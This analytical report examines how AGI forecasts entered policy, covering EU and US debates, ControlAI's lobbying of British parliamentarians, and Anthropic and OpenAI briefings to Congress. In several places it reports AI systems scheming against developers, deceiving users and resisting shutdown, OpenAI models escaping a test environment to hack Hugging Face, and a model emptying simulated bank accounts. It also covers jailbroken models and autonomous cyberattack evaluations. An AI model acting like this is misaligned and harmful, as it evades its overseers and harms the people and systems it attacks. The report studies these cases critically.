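Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave the earliest date. In May 2025 she told the EU's annual budget conference that when the current budget was negotiated, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that this was now expected in 2026. She was arguing that the budget should be more flexible because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next seven-year cycle.

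She did not use the term AGI, and "approach human reasoning" could mean many things. But she moved a forecast by about 24 years in a speech about how to spend public money.

In November 2025 dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim and to base such statements on evidence. They objected mainly to her sources. According to the letter, the European Commission had responded to a request for documents by pointing to statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who all ran companies that stood to gain if governments believed them.

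If the signatories described the answer correctly, the prediction took an unusually short path into an official text. Company heads made it in public, and von der Leyen, the head of the EU's executive, repeated it as a general expectation. Listeners could not tell that "we expect" came from three people with a commercial interest in the prediction. The effect on policy is less clear, because a flexible budget is a sensible response to uncertainty about technology, and von der Leyen could have argued for one without giving a year.

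### The charge that forecasts distort policy

Salvaggio relies mainly on a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Seventy-six percent said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. He concludes that most researchers do not think AGI is imminent and asks why policymakers act as if it were.

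The survey asked researchers about a method, so it does not quite support that conclusion about a date. A researcher could doubt that bigger versions of today's models will lead to AGI and still expect somebody to find a better method within five years. He would have done better to cite the older survey that asked researchers for dates. The AAAI result does undermine the claim that building more data centres is guaranteed to produce AGI, which is roughly what Altman told Trump.

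Salvaggio's other objections do not depend on when AGI might arrive. He warns of "generality debt", in which people put off difficult decisions because a future general system is supposed to solve them. For example, some experts would use more energy now in the hope that AGI will work out how to fix the climate. He also points out that labour unions have had little say in a project whose widely accepted aim is to transform work. He recommends asking for specific goals and being especially suspicious of industry proposals centred on AGI.

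The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that AGI is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal and makes any present harm look small. It cites Eric Schmidt, who played down the climate harm from data centres by arguing that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. Nobody can check that claim, because AGI does not exist. AI Now adds that warnings about extinction have the same effect as sales pitches, since both make AI look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

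AI Now also cites a historical precedent. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI. Its supporters hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme did not meet its own goals. The Commission's proposal is strikingly similar, with China in Japan's place, but one failure forty years ago is weak evidence that today's much more capable systems will stall too. A forecast is also not false just because some people profit from it, though that is a good reason to ask for evidence from people who don't.

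Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had made a similar case before these episodes. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), he argued that leaders did not seem to appreciate how many assumptions such claims involve: that recent gains from more data and computing power will continue, that companies can keep paying for them, and that systems that reproduce statistical patterns can match the breadth of human intelligence. He suggested that leaders ask whether worry about superintelligence was diverting resources from known problems, justifying costly policies, or shutting people out of the debate.

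O'Shaughnessy gave examples of each. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for AI models but said the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy thought this let Altman avoid hard questions about the products OpenAI was already selling. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with developers that year applied only to models more powerful than any then available. O'Shaughnessy also argued that belief in imminent superintelligence could lead officials to favour harsher chip restrictions than the benefits justify, and that once security councils take over AI policy, civil rights groups and poorer countries are excluded from the discussions.

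Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who had both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argued in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in September 2025, that Washington was so preoccupied with the race to AGI that it was neglecting to adopt AI that already worked, while China was spreading AI through its industries and government. On this view, the Commission's recommendation could have made the United States less competitive by spending heavily in pursuit of a breakthrough while agencies struggled to buy and use ordinary software.

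Believers in near-term AGI should take this objection most seriously, because it applies even if AGI is near. A government that cannot adopt today's systems is unlikely to cope well with stronger ones. But the two aims compete less than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. The companies were already financing the race, and training officials to use current tools costs little by comparison, so the attention of senior people is probably scarcer than money.

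### The case for preparing early

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, thinks the forecasts have had too little effect. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he says that many people in Washington are unaware that AGI could come soon, partly because AI researchers used to think telling them was dangerous. He gives the country perhaps three years, or 1,000 days.

He separates two races that the Commission had combined. One is the competition with China for economic and military power, which he wants the United States to win. The other is humanity's race against time to control "artificial superintelligence or AGI itself". He believes that treating the two as one risks catastrophe. His programme has three parts. "Protect" covers tighter export controls, defences against attacks on AI projects and research into keeping AI under control. "Promote" covers faster adoption, more power plants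 and exports of American AI. "Prepare" covers classified testing, early warning of foreign AGI programmes and better information for Congress. He also raises a treaty with China and nationalisation of the companies, both of which he calls unthinkable.

Beall admits that nobody has technical certainty about what will happen, and he relies on the judgement of the people building the systems, which the critics distrust. His best argument is about the danger of waiting. He compares AGI to Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001, which he blames more on a failure of imagination than on a lack of data. The comparison is persuasive about surprise attacks, but it relies on warnings that came true, which are the ones people remember. A government that acted on every warning of this kind would spend a lot on threats that never appeared.

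The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) argues that AGI is near without giving a date. It reports on a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The Future of Life Institute was a partner and paid for the work. Participants gave several definitions of AGI, from "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power to "deception machines" that leave governments permanently uncertain about what is happening. Some warned against treating any single forecast as a firm basis for policy.

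But they broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning. The report recommends "no-regrets" steps, worth taking whether AGI came in three years or thirty. Agencies could test models themselves, rehearse crises in war games, agree on channels through which companies report incidents, and create a central office, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, to bring the information together. It also suggests watching for particular abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods.

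Participants in this meeting agreed with the critics on several points. They doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI could work, because the original depended on secrecy and government control, while AI research is largely private, global and open. They rejected the idea of a simple race with China and noted that China, in its "AI Plus" strategy, favours using AI across existing industries. They also thought that competition between companies was setting the pace more than competition between states. So the two sides differ less about the evidence than about what to do when it is inconclusive. The critics fear that preparing for AGI will crowd out work on present problems, while the planners worry that nobody will prepare until it is too late.

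"No regrets" slightly overstates the case for the planners' list. A new coordination office needs staff, and war games take up senior officials' time, which Horowitz and Kahn would rather spend on adoption. But these demands are small next to those of a Manhattan Project, and independent testing would help with today's models too.

### How the claims have held up

By late 2026 only one of the deadlines was about to expire.

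| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, as Kang and Metz report | The industry will achieve AGI in Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Klein, to Buchanan | The most transformative technology is two to three years away | 2027 to 2028 | Open |
| Von der Leyen | AI will approach human reasoning | End of 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "approach" |
| Beall | About 1,000 days to prepare | Around 2028 | Open |

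Von der Leyen's forecast looks less foolish now than it did to the scientists who objected to it. A supporter could cite the proposed mathematical proofs and GPT-6 Astra's progress on unfamiliar games, while a critic could cite the model's failures at ordinary office work. Even if the forecast proves right, the scientists' complaint that she relied on sales talk is still valid, because a correct forecast can be based on poor sources.

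Some of the sceptics' technical claims have held up poorly. O'Shaughnessy expected the rising cost of computing to be hard to sustain, and wrote of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars more on training. Sixteen months later, Stargate's partners were promising $100 billion. He also thought AI systems could not cope with unfamiliar events, a claim that is harder to defend after Astra's results on games it had never seen. The AAAI researchers' doubts about scaling are harder to judge. Developers have changed how they train and run models as well as making them larger, so a researcher who answered "unlikely" can attribute the progress to the new methods rather than to scaling.

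Astra does not clearly meet any of the main definitions of AGI, so it does not vindicate the people who promised AGI by a certain date, either. Altman's promise to Trump is also weak because his own company can announce that he has kept it, and its president has come close to doing so. Nobody has reported a definition of AGI from the call, so Trump has no agreed test to hold Altman to.

The fear that AGI forecasts would dominate policy has only partly come true. In the cases with a public record, the forecasts led to a committee and a line in a budget speech, and helped promote a private investment already under way. Critics make the stronger claim that the forecasts drew attention away from privacy, jobs and adoption. This is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than measurements of how much attention shifted. Testing it would require something like counting hearings and staff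 hours before and after the forecasts began, and even then it would be hard to separate the forecasts' effect from that of real progress in the technology.

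## Briefing British parliamentarians on superintelligence

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has briefed well over a hundred British parliamentarians since late 2024 on the risk that such systems could cause human extinction. It has published a detailed account of how its staff got the meetings, what they were asked and how many parliamentarians agreed to support the campaign. Few others who told governments that AGI was near have described how they went about it.

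Nearly all of this evidence comes from ControlAI or its allies, who have good reason to present the campaign as a success. A ControlAI policy adviser who took part in more than 140 briefings supplied most of the detail.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's method has five steps: contact a parliamentarian, hold a briefing, ask for a signature on a statement, encourage the signatory to speak out, and turn that support into action in Parliament. The adviser began by looking for members with a known interest in AI. This was slow, and messages to members with no such interest worked better than expected. Members get so much mail that those who didn't reply had often just missed the email, so the adviser kept writing. Nobody was angry about the repeated messages, and a few people were grateful for them.

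By mid-May 2025 the adviser had briefed over 70 parliamentarians. A little over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, who sit in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Eight further meetings were with staff only. By early 2026 the total had reached 140 briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians. The mix was then 42 percent MPs, 35 percent peers and 22 percent devolved members.

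ControlAI asked the people it briefed to sign a short statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that specialised AI benefits science and public services, but that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

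A careful politician could sign this statement without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone, because the sentence about extinction only reports what others have said. Signatories make the claim about superintelligence themselves, but the statement does not define the word. It also contains no call for a ban, which later became ControlAI's main demand.

In May 2025 the adviser reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met had signed. A year later, an Effective Altruism Forum assessment co-written by lgonza put the rate at about 48.5 percent and the total at 125 signatories. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons.

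The 48.5 percent covers only politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign. It excludes those who signed by email or before their meeting started, and those who never answered an invitation. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by then. If each was with one undecided politician, 48.5 percent of them would give about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 must have come some other way. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten of those to the more than 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent parliamentarians. Some of the other signatories may have followed colleagues who had already signed.

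### What members and their staff knew

The adviser estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of them had used ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks such as help with a speech. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. The chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which was taking evidence on AI, opened one session by admitting that "many of us" struggle to keep up.

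Staff knew slightly more, but few had followed the debate about AI's risks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Hardly anyone in these offices had time to read research papers. Several people told the adviser that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They also liked being able to ask what they called silly questions.

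The adviser heard some surprisingly basic views. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian was confident that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. The adviser explained that a system might do so simply because it had worked out that its developer's intended approach was not the best way to achieve its goal. Parliamentarians were also very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to.

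These misunderstandings concern how AI systems are made and who would intervene if something went wrong, not where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. A precise definition of superintelligence would not have corrected any of them. The adviser recommended replacing terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" with plain explanations. That was sensible for a first meeting, but it makes it harder to know what people thought "superintelligent" meant when they signed.

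### How the briefers made their case

The adviser began by showing parliamentarians the 2023 statement that ControlAI's own text refers to, which compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Opening by simply claiming that AI could cause extinction would have invited the obvious reply, "How so?", which a policy adviser from a small nonprofit had little authority to answer. The adviser went through the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians would read down the page, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates was there. After that, the adviser explained why these people were worried.

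This was a good way to get attention, but it mainly taught the audience that eminent people were afraid. Some parliamentarians suspected that the company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. The adviser answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. That is a good reply to the charge of greed, but it doesn't help much with the possibility that sincere experts are wrong.

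The adviser wanted phrases that a politician could repeat to a constituent. One was that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on large amounts of data rather than writing its abilities line by line, and then have trouble working out how it does what it does. Another was that companies are building agents that act on their own as well as tools that people use. As evidence, the adviser often cited tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, partly because Apollo had a video of under two minutes and The Times had covered the results. Press cuttings were especially popular, and people often asked to keep them.

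The adviser also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies have to show are safe before the public uses them. Parliamentarians usually accepted the comparison, although discussing bridges could use up time meant for AI. The comparison supports regulation better than it supports a ban. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because they know roughly what loads it will carry, and we allow bridges because they can be tested in this way. ControlAI's case for prohibition also depends on the claim that no such test will be possible for superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

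Two other responses came up repeatedly. Some people were defeatist, pointing out that governments had not even managed to remove harmful videos from social media. The adviser replied that this was a reason to act before the technology was released. Others accepted the problem and wanted to know what one politician could do about it. One of them interrupted halfway through to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, the adviser brought up practical next steps much earlier in briefings.

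When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word because leading scientists described the danger that way, and because it would lose trust if it softened the message for a nervous audience and people found out. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

That disproves the prediction that nobody would sign. It does not show that the blunt wording worked better than a milder one, which might have attracted two or three times as many signatures. But ControlAI wanted politicians to say publicly that they took the risk of extinction seriously, and more signatures on a vaguer statement would not have achieved that.

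The adviser also noticed fewer differences between parties than expected. A politician's background mattered more, for example whether they had studied computing or worked on another problem that requires many countries to cooperate.

### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The campaign counts two House of Lords debates in January 2026 among its results. The Conservative peer Lord Fairfax secured the first, on 8 January. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the parliamentary record, he thanks ControlAI for help with his speech and asks the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". Peers could get background without relying on campaigners, because the House of Lords Library had published a paper for the debate. It takes about 15 minutes to read and covers benefits as well as risks.

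The second debate, on 29 January, included a call for a moratorium. One speaker repeated Baroness Harding's comparison, made in the chamber three days earlier, with the Warnock committee on in vitro fertilisation. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long, and other countries followed. This comparison suits ControlAI's purposes better than the one with bridges because it concerns a limit on something nobody could yet do.

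Ministers stayed cautious. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans to regulate superintelligence, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that its definition and feasibility were still under debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Her answer was accurate but did not say what the government would do.

In March 2026 MPs proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could be the first time a law defines superintelligence.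 The amendment describes it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May.

Sobel's next proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, went much further. ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September. He told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

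ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill does not define superintelligence by comparing it with human minds, so it would allow a system that was better than every human at mathematics, medicine and law but could not do such damage, and it might ban one that was good at little besides hacking.

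A court might find this easier to apply than Bostrom's definition, but it would be difficult to prove that a system could defeat the army without letting it try. The draft therefore also covers "precursors", which the government would have to monitor or restrict. These include computing power and four skills: cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.

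The bill's strictest rule on precursors would make it an offence to intentionally work towards AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with little human direction. The maximum penalties would be the same as for building superintelligence: life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. An MP who supported the bill as a precaution against superintelligence, which does not exist, would also be voting to criminalise work that the leading developers are already doing.

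Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May, 93 Westminster members had signed the milder statement, so much of the support seems to have survived the move from regulation to a ban, though some of the letter's signatories may have been new.

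The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law, and very few bills from individual members pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that day that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

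Parliament had scheduled the bill's next stage, the second reading, for 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate it that day. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on advanced AI, which Davies (2026) describes in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

Some commentators thought the effort was pointless. *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026), in The Spectator Australia, compared the peers who raised the subject to Caligula, the Roman emperor who declared war on the sea god Neptune. Britain clearly can't stop American or Chinese companies by itself, and ControlAI doesn't claim that it can. It presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. It's fair to question whether a country with few leading developers of its own would have much influence on such an agreement,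 but the example of the Warnock committee suggests that it might.

### The message in other people's words

ControlAI wanted politicians and journalists to pass on its message, but they changed it when they did. The clearest example is a Fortune article, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed begins with British lawmakers' worries about AGI, which he writes could be as little as three years away. He then introduces a campaign, backed by more than 125 of these lawmakers, for the government to recognise "such nonhuman 'superintelligence'" as a threat to national and global security.

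The 125 lawmakers had signed a statement about superintelligence that does not mention AGI, but a reader of the article would conclude that they considered AGI a danger to the nation and expected it by 2029. A minister who learned of the campaign from the article might prepare for the wrong technology, or might take AGI to mean a capable office assistant and dismiss the lawmakers' concerns.

The request also changed, because the statement calls for binding regulation, while Ahmed describes a campaign for formal recognition of a threat, which a government could give in a speech. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who he says is leading the effort, told him that success would mean serious investment in British AI, official recognition of the threat from superintelligence, and "guardrails". The statement does not mention investment. Investment is compatible with the campaign, which favours specialised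 AI, but a government could provide it and ignore the other aims.

ControlAI's statement contains no date or probability, but some politicians were more specific. Lord Fairfax warned that there might be only about five years to act. Sobel told MPs that the heads of AI companies put the chance that AI ends all human life at between 10 and 25 percent, a claim that UnHerd (2026) quoted in a sceptical reply. Lake called for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", which suggests a system that has escaped control, whereas the draft bill would ban a system that could escape it.

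These changes are partly a sign that the briefings worked. The adviser had wanted people to be able to explain the problem in their own words, and a politician who only recites a campaign's text may not have understood it. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence research institute RUSI, a former defence secretary drew on his years in office to compare superintelligence with nuclear war. An article like that is better evidence of engagement than a name on a list. But when every supporter has a different version, a minister can't easily tell what they agree on.

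### How much the briefings achieved

In their assessment, lgonza and a co-author call ControlAI's work in Parliament one of the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns they found in recent British political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft. To their credit, the two authors disclose all this and ask readers for criticism, but they also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

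They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns, several of which have enough data to work out how quickly they recruited MPs.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on risks from superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
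| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI's rate is level with Zero Hour's and well below the other two. Its overall rate looks higher because it includes many peers and members of devolved legislatures. The rate also depends on the start date. The assessment counts from December 2024, but ControlAI's adviser dates the first briefings to September, which would lower the rate to about 28 MPs a year.

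The claim about resources is more convincing, because ControlAI got a lot out of a small team, even if it was not especially fast. It had about three people working on the British Parliament, no contacts there at the start and a subject that most members had never considered. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, while the Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Signing a parliamentary motion is also easy.

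Comparisons with other campaigns can't show how the briefings affected anyone's understanding. The people who accepted an invitation were probably more open to the message than those who ignored it, and nobody has tested a similar group that ControlAI did not brief. ControlAI could have run such a test with little effort by inviting members in random order, asking everyone the same few questions at the start of the meeting, and comparing the answers of those who had already heard from it with the answers of those who hadn't. A signature shows that someone was willing to be associated with the statement, but it is weak evidence of what they think superintelligence is.

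ControlAI would reply that the signatures are meant to build common knowledge, not to test what politicians understand. By common knowledge it means that politicians know about the problem and also know that their colleagues do. A member who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of respectable names reduces that fear. On this view, signatures should become easier to get as the list grows.

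The figures fit that theory. If ControlAI calculated its conversion rate the same way in both years, about six in ten of the later meetings ended in a signature, compared with one in three of the early ones. But by then the adviser also had much more practice, and AI was in the news far more. The published total has barely risen since, from 125 in early May 2026 to "over 125" in September, when Sobel wrote about his bill. ControlAI may have turned its attention to the ban, or it may have already reached most of the people who were easy to persuade.

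Other groups besides ControlAI were also talking to politicians. An MP who opened a debate in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Technology companies had much better access to the government itself. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI that ministers held with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers and peers were easier to reach, but they can't commit the government to anything.

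The government changed its tone in November 2026. On the 30th, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI systems might build their successors without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his promises to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, and the September letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency.

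Burnham instead cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though the institute said it remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also referred to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced services offline the week before and showed signs of AI assistance. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought the prime minister had become "truly exercised" about AI only after the attack and the letter.

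The campaign may still have helped, since a prime minister can take up a subject more easily when dozens of parliamentarians from several parties have already done so. Burnham called for transparency, independent checks and human control, but he did not adopt the campaign's main demand or rule out systems that ControlAI wants to make illegal.

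## Showing Claude Mythos to Congress

ControlAI's adviser had to persuade British politicians with press cuttings and a short video of someone else's tests, but an AI company can demonstrate the model itself. At a closed session on 13 May 2026, members of the US House Homeland Security Committee watched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview search for software weaknesses and, according to the chairman, use one to empty bank accounts.

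Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It did not release the model to the public because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It first gave access to selected companies and agencies so that they could repair their systems. Members of Congress who described the briefings that spring talked about banks, water plants and China, but not about AGI or superintelligence.

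### Who met whom, and how we know

OpenAI and Anthropic began with committee staff. Each company gave them a classified briefing in late April, a committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). The aide said the briefings covered the newest models, the danger to critical infrastructure and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Both companies confirmed the briefings, and OpenAI said it had also met with other committees and the White House that week.

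Anthropic's session on 13 May was for members. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* cites a report by The Hill that Logan Graham, who runs the team that probes Anthropic's models for dangers, led the session with Josh Tilstra from the company's national security policy staff. The Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and the Democrats Lou Correa and James Walkinshaw spoke about it publicly. Several of the people with most reason to attend missed it, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez. Ramirez's office said staff would brief her afterwards.

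The accounts of what Anthropic showed do not quite match. An unnamed aide said that members saw how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". Correa told Politico that Anthropic had used Mythos to demonstrate "how to break into my bank account". *New era of cyber threats* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) quotes him as saying that the presenters analysed weaknesses in the code and "would be able" to break in and steal. Garbarino went further in June, saying in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) that Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a bank and empty accounts, and that the model did so and then repaired the flaw.

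These may be three descriptions of the same run, but they differ on what the model did. In one it analysed a weakness, in another it showed how a theft would work, and in the third it carried one out. The bank was almost certainly a simulation, since emptying a real one would be a crime, but this detail is missing from all three descriptions. There is no transcript, so nobody outside the room can tell which description is right.

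Afterwards, committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic. The May session had been closed but not classified, so it could not cover secret intelligence about who else was building such tools.

In late July Sam Altman went to Washington to preview OpenAI's next models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had said the meetings would partly cover what the models can do at work and how they might affect jobs, according to Exame's *OpenAI apresentará novos modelos de IA ao governo Trump* (2026). On 21 July, the day Exame published that report, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

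Altman met the Republican senators Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted on 29 July, their spokespeople confirmed to Reuters (CNA, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent with US senators*). Reporters saw him enter the office of Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and he was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Altman said he had discussed the break-in "a little bit" but that it was not the focus. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI's systems might have hacked anyone else, he answered, "I mean there could be, yeah" (Free Press Journal, *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*). It is not publicly known what he told the senators about the new models, and no report mentions a live run.

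| Session | Presenter and audience | On the record | Known only from unnamed people, or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April, classified | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, to House committee staff | Both companies confirm that they briefed staff | The topics, and that the sessions were classified |
| 13 May, closed | Anthropic to House committee members | Three members' remarks; the committee's own later summary | Most of the questions members asked; which software the model attacked |
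| 29 July, private meetings | Altman to individual senators | Some of the names; Altman's remarks to reporters | What he said about the next models |

### What one successful run can establish

A demonstration is good evidence that something is possible. A member who suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating could watch the model work through a problem and drop the suspicion without understanding a benchmark. Garbarino said that anyone who sat through the demonstration would see the need to act soon.

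The demonstration is poor evidence of how often the model succeeds. If a model completes an attack in 30 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 66 percent for three attempts and 97 percent for ten. A presenter who can rehearse, or choose among several tasks, will nearly always have a success to show. Anthropic has not said how often it had tried the task beforehand, and any sensible presenter would have picked one that the model could do reliably. Even if Anthropic had picked a task blindly and run it once, a success would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as about one in 20.

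The cost of an attack also matters, because an attack that needs a fortune in computing power is a threat mainly to rich targets such as banks, but a few dollars' worth is enough to threaten small businesses across the country, such as dentists' offices. The target's defences matter most, because a real bank has people and software watching for intruders.

Public accounts of the 13 May demonstration do not mention a comparison. The committee had seen a better design three weeks earlier, when researchers from a counterterrorism centre in the Department of Homeland Security let House members question AI models whose safeguards had been removed. According to a Politico report in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), the centre had given two models the same request for help with a violent attack. The model with safeguards refused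 and the one without them complied, which isolates the effect of the safeguards. The researchers also concealed the models' names, so the session could not advertise them.

Garbarino was struck that a model answered one of his questions in under three seconds, but speed is not evidence that the answer was correct, or that it gave a criminal anything a search engine would not. Another member, August Pfluger, described the session as "very scary." Vivid demonstrations seem to alarm people whether or not a company is selling something.

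### Ten attempts instead of one

Britain's AI Security Institute had already published the kind of evidence that the committee's session lacked. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

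Claude Mythos completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, a little past halfway. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 across all its attempts.

The institute also reported that it limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and that the model was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker who used more tokens would therefore probably succeed more often than 3 in 10 times.

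In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That is double the first version's success rate, but ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better. The true rate could be between about 7 and 65 percent for the first version and between 26 and 88 percent for the second. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

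A second test gives more reason to think the improvement is real. It simulates an attack on the kind of industrial control equipment that runs power stations and waterworks. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and could not complete the attack. The newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Garbarino said he feared that attackers would shut a gas pipeline or change the amount of chlorine in drinking water, and this test is more directly relevant to that fear than the bank example is.

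Both simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders, and the model started inside the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. It would not say whether the model could defeat well-defended ones. Representative Michael McCaul, by contrast, spoke after the committee's briefings of "the amount of destruction that Mythos can do if it's in the wrong hands".

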